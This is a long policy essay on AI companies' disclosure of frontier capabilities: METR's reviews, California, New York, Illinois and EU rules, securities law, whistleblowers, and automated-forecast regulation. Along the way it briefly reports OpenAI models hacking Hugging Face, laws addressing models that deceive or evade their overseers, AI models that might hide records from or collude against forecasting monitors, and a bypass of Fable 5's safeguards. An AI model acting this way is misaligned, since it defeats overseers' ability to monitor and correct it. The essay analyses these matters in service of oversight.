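Anthropic's veto in the spring was less dangerous than it sounds, because METR could tell the public throughout that a review was under way. People would have asked why if the review had never appeared, whereas a company could have left the *Frontier Risk Report* silently without facing that question. Under the approach to transparency it published in October 2026, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This is an improvement, since readers at least know which conclusions they can't check.

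METR's findings are some evidence that it is independent. It told Anthropic that one risk report did not support its own conclusion, and it publicly contradicted the impression left by another. Commercial pressure could also have pushed the November assessment in either direction. Chan and Huamani note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. News that its research had doubled in speed might attract investors, but it might equally attract regulators.

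Checks that rely on the good judgment of METR's current staff might not work with a weaker evaluator or a less cooperative company. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Unlike most auditors, METR can't demand documents and needs a company's goodwill to return the next year.

### Evidence or a verdict?

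Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should prioritize producing new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Many proposals would instead have them verify that companies keep their safety promises. But companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too general to prove or disprove, no company's public claims cover all the important questions, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. An evaluator who confirms that a company followed its own policy may therefore tell the public very little about whether the policy works.

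With public disclosure, companies would learn from one another how to train and monitor models safely. Competitors share such details mainly through public documents, because social and legal reasons make it hard to share them privately. Scientists outside the companies could also contribute, and because they have less to gain from fast progress, they might balance safety and speed differently. Everyone could see the evidence and methods behind a conclusion, so it would be easier to recognize an evaluator who was careless or too friendly to a company.

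METR's investigation of how OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face came fairly close to this ideal. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code. Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as the investigators can. Outsiders must still trust that METR isn't lying, but they don't have to trust its scientific judgment.

The November assessment, six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell far short of what the essay called for. Most of the useful evidence in an incident investigation concerns what went wrong, so competitors who read it mainly learn to avoid the same mistake. But the evidence that would best inform the public about a company's research speed could also help competitors speed up their own research. Cotra accepts that companies will redact some intellectual property, but the essay offers no rule for cases where the document that provides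 the evidence is itself the secret.

Verification is more useful in such cases than Cotra's argument suggests. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a specific claim, and METR could compare it with the private report and publish the result without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. Developers could make such checks easier by stating an estimate, a range and a baseline whenever they report on a threshold. An evaluator could then confirm that the public numbers match the private ones, even if the company would not publish the data behind them.

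## What laws and bills require

METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions because it was working there by invitation. A law can limit a company's control over disclosure by specifying what it must report, when and to whom. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for frontier developers. The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice that describes how developers can comply with the safety rules in its AI Act.

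| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 | July 2025, for companies that sign |
| Does it cover internal models? | Yes, in the safety framework and in confidential summaries | Yes, in the safety framework | Much as in California | Partly, but the full report is due only when a model goes on the EU market |
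| Does it require forecasts? | No | No | No | Yes, of when a model will pass the next risk tier |
| Who receives the information? | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public and state officials | The public, state officials and independent auditors | The EU's AI Office |
| What does the public see? | The framework, and a summary of risks at release | The framework, and a report at release | The developer's safety disclosures | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk |

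*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, lists four measures that recur in American state bills and foreign rules: a safety framework, publication of that framework, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risk. The list does not include forecasts of what future systems will be able to do.

### California's public and private reports

Most of SB 53's duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's copy of the statute (2025), these developers must publish a safety framework that covers their capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and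 the role of outside evaluators.

"Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If Claude Mythos Preview counts as a frontier model, its public report was due by April 7, when Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the model for security work. Model 2, which Anthropic did not plan to release, would not need a public report.

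The state learns about internal models through a separate, confidential report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A model would not appear in the summary just because it had become excellent at designing medicines.

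Only officials with a specific need to know may read these summaries about internal use, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. The office may forward reports of safety incidents to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, and must produce an anonymized annual report on those incidents. Neither provision covers the summaries, so the statute does not provide for even a yearly count of risky internal models.

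According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, earlier versions of the bill would have required companies to disclose their internal-use assessments publicly. Late in the process, the bill's supporters responded to opponents by making those assessments confidential, dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The lower maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

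Under the quarterly schedule, the private report can also come after the public one. If Anthropic had sent its summary on February 23, 2026, the day before its staff received Mythos Preview, the next one would have been due on May 23, more than six weeks after the public announcement.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. If a developer's framework says it will publish a report on every internal model, the developer can be fined for failing to do so. But the developer decides what to promise, and it can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

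The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban might cover Anthropic's public claim that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", since Anthropic expressed less certainty in its private report. But Anthropic would have a good defense, because the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, and the company's best estimate was below a factor of two.

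A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign government copied an unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it as a theft of weights. Deception by a model counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

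SB 53's computing threshold may be its largest gap. According to Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, but his figure may leave out later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, all of which SB 53 counts along with the original training run. If his figure includes them, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish reports on most of those models, though the company did. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says a handful of models exceed the threshold, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As methods improve, companies can build more capable models with less computing power, so the models above the threshold will not necessarily be the most dangerous.

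California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definition, but it cannot make the change itself. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, but lawmakers removed that power.

Supporters see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report that Ball advised on, explain that policymakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the state some means of checking them. Ziosi and colleagues want California to expand independent evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that improves itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would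 Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls "mere transparency" insufficient, and California does not require that transparency for internal models.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law more closely, as Davis Polk explains. The framework required by the act must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists only these contents for smaller frontier developers' public reports: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, supported languages and types of output, intended uses, and restrictions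 on use. None of these would help a software maintainer prepare for the model.

New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts contained.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This could catch a company that breaks its own framework, but the auditor does not have to report how capable the next model is. The audit and framework duties begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier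 AI Safety Law*, 2026).

All three state laws require public reports when a model is released, though they differ on audits and deadlines. On disclosure of future capabilities, they are therefore closer to the national standard that Davis Wright Tremaine thinks already exists than to the emerging patchwork that Levi and colleagues describe.

### Europe's confidential forecasts

Only the European Code requires companies to say when they expect more dangerous models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to define tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. In its safety framework, the company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company may draw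 on surveys and on forecasts it makes with other developers. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

A probability distribution would be more useful than a range because the AI Office could score it. Suppose a company gives a 20% chance of passing the next tier by June 2027, 50% by December 2027 and 80% by June 2028. If it passes the tier in September 2027, the three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04, an average of 0.11. A company that had written "between 6 and 18 months" could claim to be right if it passed the tier at any point in a 12-month period. The Code allows both formats and does not require anyone to score the estimates afterwards.

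The public may never see these forecasts. The AI Office gets the complete framework and must keep it confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. Companies publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive details, which could easily include the expected date of a more capable model. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with California, where companies publish the risk assessments in a release report instead of giving them only to a regulator.

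The Code also treats information about future developments as "subject to change", so a company can revise an honest estimate without breaking a promise. This makes companies more willing to give realistic dates, but it would also let them repeatedly change dates they find inconvenient. The AI Office could discourage that by publishing how often companies revised their estimates, but not the estimates themselves.

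Companies can refuse to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The act's main duties concern models on the European market. Signatories' safety frameworks must take account of models that are still in development or used internally, but the code does not require a separate full report on a model that stays inside the company.

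### Federal rules and proposals

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to inform the Commerce Department about current and planned training runs above 10^26 operations, the security of their model weights, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reports that would also have covered companies' plans for the next six months. The information would have gone to the government, not the public. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect.

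In 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). But a company that follows such advice voluntarily can still set the terms of access and publication.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had presented to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same thresholds, but to decide which risks a company must describe. A spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics said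 the draft would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts.

The draft also required the danger to be imminent, which would be hard to prove for an internal model. To prove it, officials would need to know what the model can do, how staff use it and how well the company guards it. A strict standard for intervention therefore only makes sense if companies also have a strong duty to report.

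Amodei proposed such a duty on November 30. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the fullest account of the five principles that he wants in any federal law:

1. Companies would assess the risks every time they start training a frontier model or begin to use one internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents, and share the most sensitive information with independent evaluators or regulators.
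2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, under a defined administrative process.
3. Frontier companies would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would keep AI from fully automating its own improvement. One way to do this is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build future ones.
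5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh describes thresholds that block a more capable model unless its developer has made matching gains in safety and security.

The first principle would close the main gap in the state laws, because its two triggers come before release. It still doesn't require forecasts, and how much the public would learn is uncertain, because Amodei clearly promises disclosure only of serious incidents. The second principle has a lower bar than the leaked draft, because "unacceptable" risk can include a danger that is months away. The requirement for a defined process responds to the secret rejections of models that VandeHei reported.

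To enforce the waiting period, a regulator would need developers to disclose when training ended and whether the new model is "significantly" more capable. A developer that trains almost continuously could dispute both. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for any model that "advances the frontier". During that time, staff may use the model for safety and security work but not for research to improve future models' capabilities. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends.

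If internal use and the waiting period began on the same day, a regulator could receive the 14-day report that Delaney and colleagues propose just as the developer was allowed to start using the model to work on its successor. A wait of 60 to 90 days would give the regulator 46 to 76 days to read the report and ask questions.

According to Parekh, Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause may well be sensible, but it means that under laws like SB 53 the company may not have to publish anything about those models for now.

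After Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all and noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. In his second essay, Amodei partly concedes this, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should still be free to pass stronger rules and that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. However, he considers Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate."

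A federal law could also weaken existing requirements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a company tested an unreleased model under a federal contract with secrecy terms, those terms might therefore override part of its duty to California. Lotz reports that Amodei wants federal law to be mostly a minimum standard that states can exceed. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor quoted by Stanton, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

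### What a company must tell investors

Securities law already requires some disclosure about AI capabilities, though its purpose is to protect investors. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business, its main risks and the trends it knows will affect its results. It must include information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and buyers can sue if its disclosures contain false statements or misleading omissions.

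Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its November 2026 stock market listing that Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company contributed in September. Investors want this number because it bears on costs and on how fast Anthropic can develop products. Outsiders can also use it to judge how far AI research has been automated, but it is a poor measure by itself. It might rise only to 95% next year even if Claude also takes over choosing which experiments to run.

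The filing's warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for a twofold speedup is also a forecast, but nobody can score it because it has no date or probability. American courts have ruled against companies that described a risk as only a possibility when it had already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over such a statement. A warning that something "may" happen is therefore legally safe only as long as the company does not know that it already has.

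Under a law Congress passed in 1995, investors generally cannot win a lawsuit against a listed company just because its forecast failed, if the company labeled the forecast as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. The law does not extend this protection to initial public offerings, so Anthropic had more reason to be vague in its first filing than it will have in later quarterly reports.

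The protection encourages companies to make forecasts but does not require any. A duty in the public interest would have to require them, since the forecasts that matter most to outsiders are often those a company would rather not make. Duties to investors and to the public also cover different facts. A new ability to attack hospital software might not change Anthropic's revenue or costs, so investors might not need to hear about it, but hospitals would. Securities law also applies only to companies that raise money from the public. At a company as large as Alphabet, an alarming result from one AI model might matter too little to the whole business to require disclosure.

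Still, investors react to news about safety. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the waiting period and the training delay, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but lawyers at a listed company would have to consider whether shareholders need to know about the next such delay.

A law on capability forecasts could protect honest mistakes, as securities law does, without focusing on investors. It could require companies to file a dated probability for each major threshold and exempt them from liability for numbers they believed when they filed. The exemption should not cover a company that reports 20% to a regulator while using 70% in its own planning documents.

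### Whistleblowers

If a company's public forecast contradicts its private plans, outsiders will usually learn of it only if an employee reports it. SB 53 protects employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to deal with the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If the report contributed to the company's decision to punish an employee, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

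Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell directors and senior officers about the reports every quarter, except reports in which that director or officer is accused.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrower than the one Ball and Kokotajlo had in mind. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices an alarming new ability may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, so it may not protect embedded evaluators. It also does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public.

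The state's annual report on whistleblowing will combine cases and leave out names, so the public may learn how many people complained but not which model they complained about. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Securities law also lets employees report suspected fraud on investors to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays rewards when a tip leads to large penalties. In 2024, whistleblowers asked the commission to investigate whether OpenAI's staff agreements illegally discouraged employees from contacting regulators. This helps when a company lies to investors about what its models can do, but not when it keeps quiet about an ability that investors have no reason to care about.

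### Free speech and compelled disclosure

American companies can challenge a disclosure law in court by arguing that it forces them to speak. Under a standard the Supreme Court set in 1985, courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make a business state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. They are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion.

In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X had sued, and the court agreed that the requirement compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. In 2025 xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies, sued California over a law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law compelled speech and would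 force it to reveal trade secrets.

A duty to publish test results should be the easiest to defend, because a result such as a model completing 140 of 250 attacks is factual. A duty to publish a catastrophic risk assessment is more open to challenge because the assessment involves judgment about a disputed subject. California reduced this problem by letting developers choose their own thresholds and methods, but this also makes their reports hard to compare.

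A forecast is plainly an opinion, so a law that made companies publish one would be more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than other disclosure laws. Existing securities disclosure rules do not fully answer that objection. In 2014, a federal appeals court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not make companies state that their products had not been found "conflict free", a label meant to discourage the trade in minerals that finances war in Congo. The court objected to making a company condemn its own products, even though the law had a humanitarian purpose. A law on AI capabilities would be easier to defend if it required a company's own probability for a measurable result, such as success in 125 of 250 trials, rather than a statement that its next model will be dangerous.

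## How disclosures feed policy and public debate

After a company reports a new capability, the report must reach someone who can do something about the danger. That person must work out what it means, because they can't tell from a score on a hacking test what would happen to a bank's payments. They also need a response prepared in advance, since designing one after the report arrives uses up the time the report was meant to give them. They need the authority, staff and tools to carry out that response.

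Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. Officials may believe a warning but have no plan, or have a plan but lack access to the model they need. When Anthropic warned of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills in April 2026, the warning spread quickly, but preparation was poor.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a program to repair important software with the model. It named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

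The public got test scores and a few examples of flaws that maintainers had already fixed. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short code that is computed from a text but can't be used to recover it. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written them down by April.

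Outsiders could interpret the announcement more easily because a government body had also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. It mainly advised organizations to install updates, control access and keep good logs.

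### What governments and banks did

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) names Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley among the banks involved. JPMorgan's chief executive could not attend. The Bank of Canada met with Canada's main banks three days later.

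Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that unnamed sources first described the meeting and that White House adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed their account on television. Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model until officials had "figured everything out." Anthropic presented the restriction as its own decision and said only that it had been in discussions with officials.

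*Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that the Treasury secretary was alarmed partly by threats to the systems that move money between banks. Somebody had connected a model's general skill to an outage that would stop banks from sending money, and a warning needs that kind of interpretation.

The government seems to have had no procedure for such a meeting. In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, Cornell law student Ovais Rehman Shah complains that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. The banks received a serious warning but were not told what they had to do. If a bank later suffers an attack, investors might sue its directors for ignoring the warning, and neither side could show what the officials had said.

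Shah wants financial regulators to decide in advance what would justify a meeting and who must attend. After the meeting, the regulators would send each institution a confidential summary, which its board's risk committee would have to consider. This plan would require few resources and make the next warning easier to act on. But it would leave out everyone who was not invited, and Shah does not propose telling the public anything.

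The Federal Reserve itself had trouble getting the model. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a republished CNBC report, says that the Fed was still seeking access on July 15, more than three months after warning the banks. Its new chair, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate, "We are not the deciders as to who has access." Without access, the Fed could repair known flaws in its own systems but could not use the model to look for unknown ones.

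The table shows how much warning each group had.

| Group | Learned of the model | Could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | By February 24 | From February 24 |
| Project Glasswing partners | Before April 7 | Many had used it for several weeks by April 7 |
| Federal Reserve | By April 7 | Still waiting on July 15 |
| More than 150 organizations added later, in 15 countries | By April 7 | From June |
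| General public | April 7 | Never, but Anthropic had released the related model Fable 5 by June 12 |

A software maintainer outside the program therefore had at most about nine weeks before a related model became more widely available, though Fable 5 came with safeguards against misuse. Other companies were catching up. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also "substantially exceeded" the UK institute's trend for hacking ability. The institute had already shortened its estimate of that ability's doubling time from eight months to 4.7 months.

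According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the US government issued its June export order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic disabled both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the updated version of Mythos Preview. This cut off defenders as well as possible attackers until the Commerce Department allowed selected "trusted partners" to regain access and then lifted the controls entirely.

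### What changed as a result

The best-documented effects on software came from access to Mythos Preview, and might have been much the same if Anthropic had never announced the model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing it, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 22, 2026) gives this figure and reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Outsiders can check Mozilla's fixes but not the larger total, most of which comes from the partners' own software.

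Anthropic reported that its scan of over 1,000 open-source projects turned up 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated as serious. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were serious. That is a good success rate, but it applies to the remaining findings only if the checked ones were a representative sample.

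Repairs were much slower. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects by May 22. Anthropic estimated that 530 of them were serious, and maintainers had fixed 75 of those. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed more time to write fixes. They understood the reports but had too few people to act on them.

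Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. This makes the project look worse than it was, because most of the findings had never reached a maintainer. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the findings that they had received and that Anthropic had not withdrawn. The count also seems to leave out what the partners fixed in their own products. Even so, the project was meant to give defenders a head start, and it had left them with many known flaws still unfixed.

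The announcement clearly caused the meetings of bankers and regulators. Anthropic claims that the announcement also led many organizations to search their own code with models anyone can use, and reports that customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 in three weeks. Some of those customers would have done this anyway, because Anthropic had just released a new tool for the purpose. It is even harder to show that the warning prevented any attacks, because few attacks could mean either that the defenders succeeded or that the danger was smaller than Anthropic thought.

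### Forecasts that trigger regulation

Jason Abaluck, an economist at Yale, would decide in advance what a warning leads to. In Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the proposal is to have AI models forecast disasters from inside the companies, and to let a high enough probability trigger regulation automatically. It works as follows:

1. A government agency, or an outside body that it hires, builds several forecasting models. They can read but not change the code, training runs and research notes at every frontier developer.
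2. Each model separately estimates the probability of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and 12 months if the company carries on as planned.
3. A dashboard shows the probabilities. To protect trade secrets, the forecasters run on isolated computers and release only the numbers, plus a sealed explanation for regulators.
4. If the probability passes a set threshold, the developer stops work on more capable models while people carry out an audit. It may resume once the forecast risk of resuming has stayed lower for a fixed period.

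Abaluck does not say whether the public would see the dashboard. Publishing it would let outsiders score the forecasts and notice if a regulator ignored an alarm, but a sudden rise could reveal that a company had made a breakthrough.

The proposal is attractive mainly because it does not require anyone to demonstrate a dangerous ability first. It also reduces the company's control over what outsiders learn, since the forecasters read the original records instead of a report. But the company, or its AI models, could keep important material out of those records. Abaluck proposes audits and severe penalties for concealment, and suggests using several kinds of forecaster, hidden from the companies, so that models are less likely to collude.

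No one has yet shown that AI can forecast catastrophes. Abaluck found in June that the best models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than proven superforecasters. AI has since caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but those questions have long records to learn from, which AI-caused disasters lack. Abaluck would therefore first test AI forecasters on frequent events, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, to see whether inside information gives them an advantage. Success there would be encouraging but would not prove that they can forecast a pandemic.

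A headline figure that shows only the largest single risk, as Abaluck suggests it might, can understate the total risk. If a company had two independent risks of 8% each, the headline figure would be 8% and would not trigger a 10% tripwire, even though the chance of at least one disaster would be about 15%.

### How many alarms would be false?

The 10% figure is Abaluck's example of an extinction risk that would clearly require immediate action. Abaluck leaves the actual threshold open, but using 10% helps show how often a good warning system would appear to be wrong.

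Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Suppose a calibrated system raises 100 separate alarms, each for an event with a 10% chance, and nobody responds. On average, 10 of the events will happen and 90 of the alarms will be false. If the alarms average 20%, about 80 will be false. A high share of false alarms is therefore not evidence that the forecasters are bad.

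Pausing is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of the event without a pause, r is the share of that probability a pause removes, L is the harm the event would do, and C is the cost of the pause. Suppose a pause costs $2 billion and halves the chance of an event that would do $100 billion of damage. If the event has a 10% chance of happening without a pause, each pause prevents an expected $5 billion of damage. A hundred such pauses would cost $200 billion and prevent about five events, or $500 billion of damage, even though in about 90 cases no event would have happened anyway.

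In this example, a pause is worth its cost whenever the probability is above 4%, so a 10% tripwire would be too high. If the damage were only $30 billion, the probability would have to exceed about 13%, and a 10% tripwire would stop too much work. No single threshold suits every danger. For extinction, even a small probability could justify an expensive pause, as Abaluck accepts.

The formula leaves out the effect of false alarms on trust. With calibrated 10% forecasts, there is a 35% chance that the first ten alarms are all false. Few politicians would support an eleventh pause after ten false alarms. One false alarm in AI came in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of its text model GPT-2 because it was unsure how people would use it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that the model turned out to be harmless but that the concern was very reasonable at the time. To preserve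 trust, a regulator could respond to a 10% forecast with an extra audit and require a pause only for a higher probability or a much worse danger.

### Forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true

A forecast is self-defeating if it prompts people to prevent the event. In the example above, the forecasters correctly gave each of 100 events a 10% chance. If the regulator pauses work every time and each pause halves the risk, only five events happen. The forecasters then appear to have overstated the risk by a factor of two.

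Scoring makes this worse. The forecasters get a Brier score of 0.05, while a rival who had said 5% each time would get 0.0475 and appear more accurate. But if the regulator had believed the rival, no forecast would have reached the tripwire, no one would have paused, and ten events would have happened. Forecasters paid by their score would learn to understate dangers that others are likely to prevent.

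One remedy is to make each forecast conditional on what people do. In Abaluck's sample question, forecasters estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 without stronger biological safeguards. If OpenAI adds the safeguards, the condition isn't met and nobody scores the forecast.

Leaving forecasts unscored when officials intervene is fairer to the forecaster, but it discards the cases in which the warning worked. The remaining cases may also be unrepresentative. If officials tend to intervene when they have other evidence of danger, the unscored cases will be the most dangerous ones, and a good forecaster will look alarmist on the rest. Asking for two probabilities, one with the safeguards and one without, helps because one of them can always be scored, but it doesn't show whether the difference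 between them was right.

This problem affects forecasts of capabilities less than forecasts of harm. A warning that a model will soon break into browsers may lead Mozilla to repair Firefox, but the repair doesn't make the model worse at a fixed test. For mild measures, such as an additional audit, a regulator could also run an experiment, ordering audits for a random half of the developers whose forecasts are close to the threshold and then comparing how many security incidents each half has.

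### Are the warnings advertising?

Announcing that a product is too powerful to sell also attracts customers and investors. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026), a prominent security expert, calls the project a "fantastic PR move" and complains that the press repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding software flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it instead of releasing the details.

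Schneier is right that the announcement was good publicity and that outsiders could not check most of the findings. The denial is less convincing, because the UK institute, which had nothing to sell, found a clear improvement over Opus 4.6 in carrying out attacks. But those tests did not measure how well the model searches large amounts of code for new flaws, and Mozilla's comparison doesn't show whether its staff put the same effort into both searches. In a fair test, several models would get the same code, budget and instructions, and outsiders would count the confirmed flaws.

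Anthropic also had a reason to withhold details, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. By convention, people who find a flaw wait up to 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix, before publishing details. The programmer Simon Willison found the restriction on the model reasonable in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), but he wrote that on the day of the announcement, before most of the results were available.

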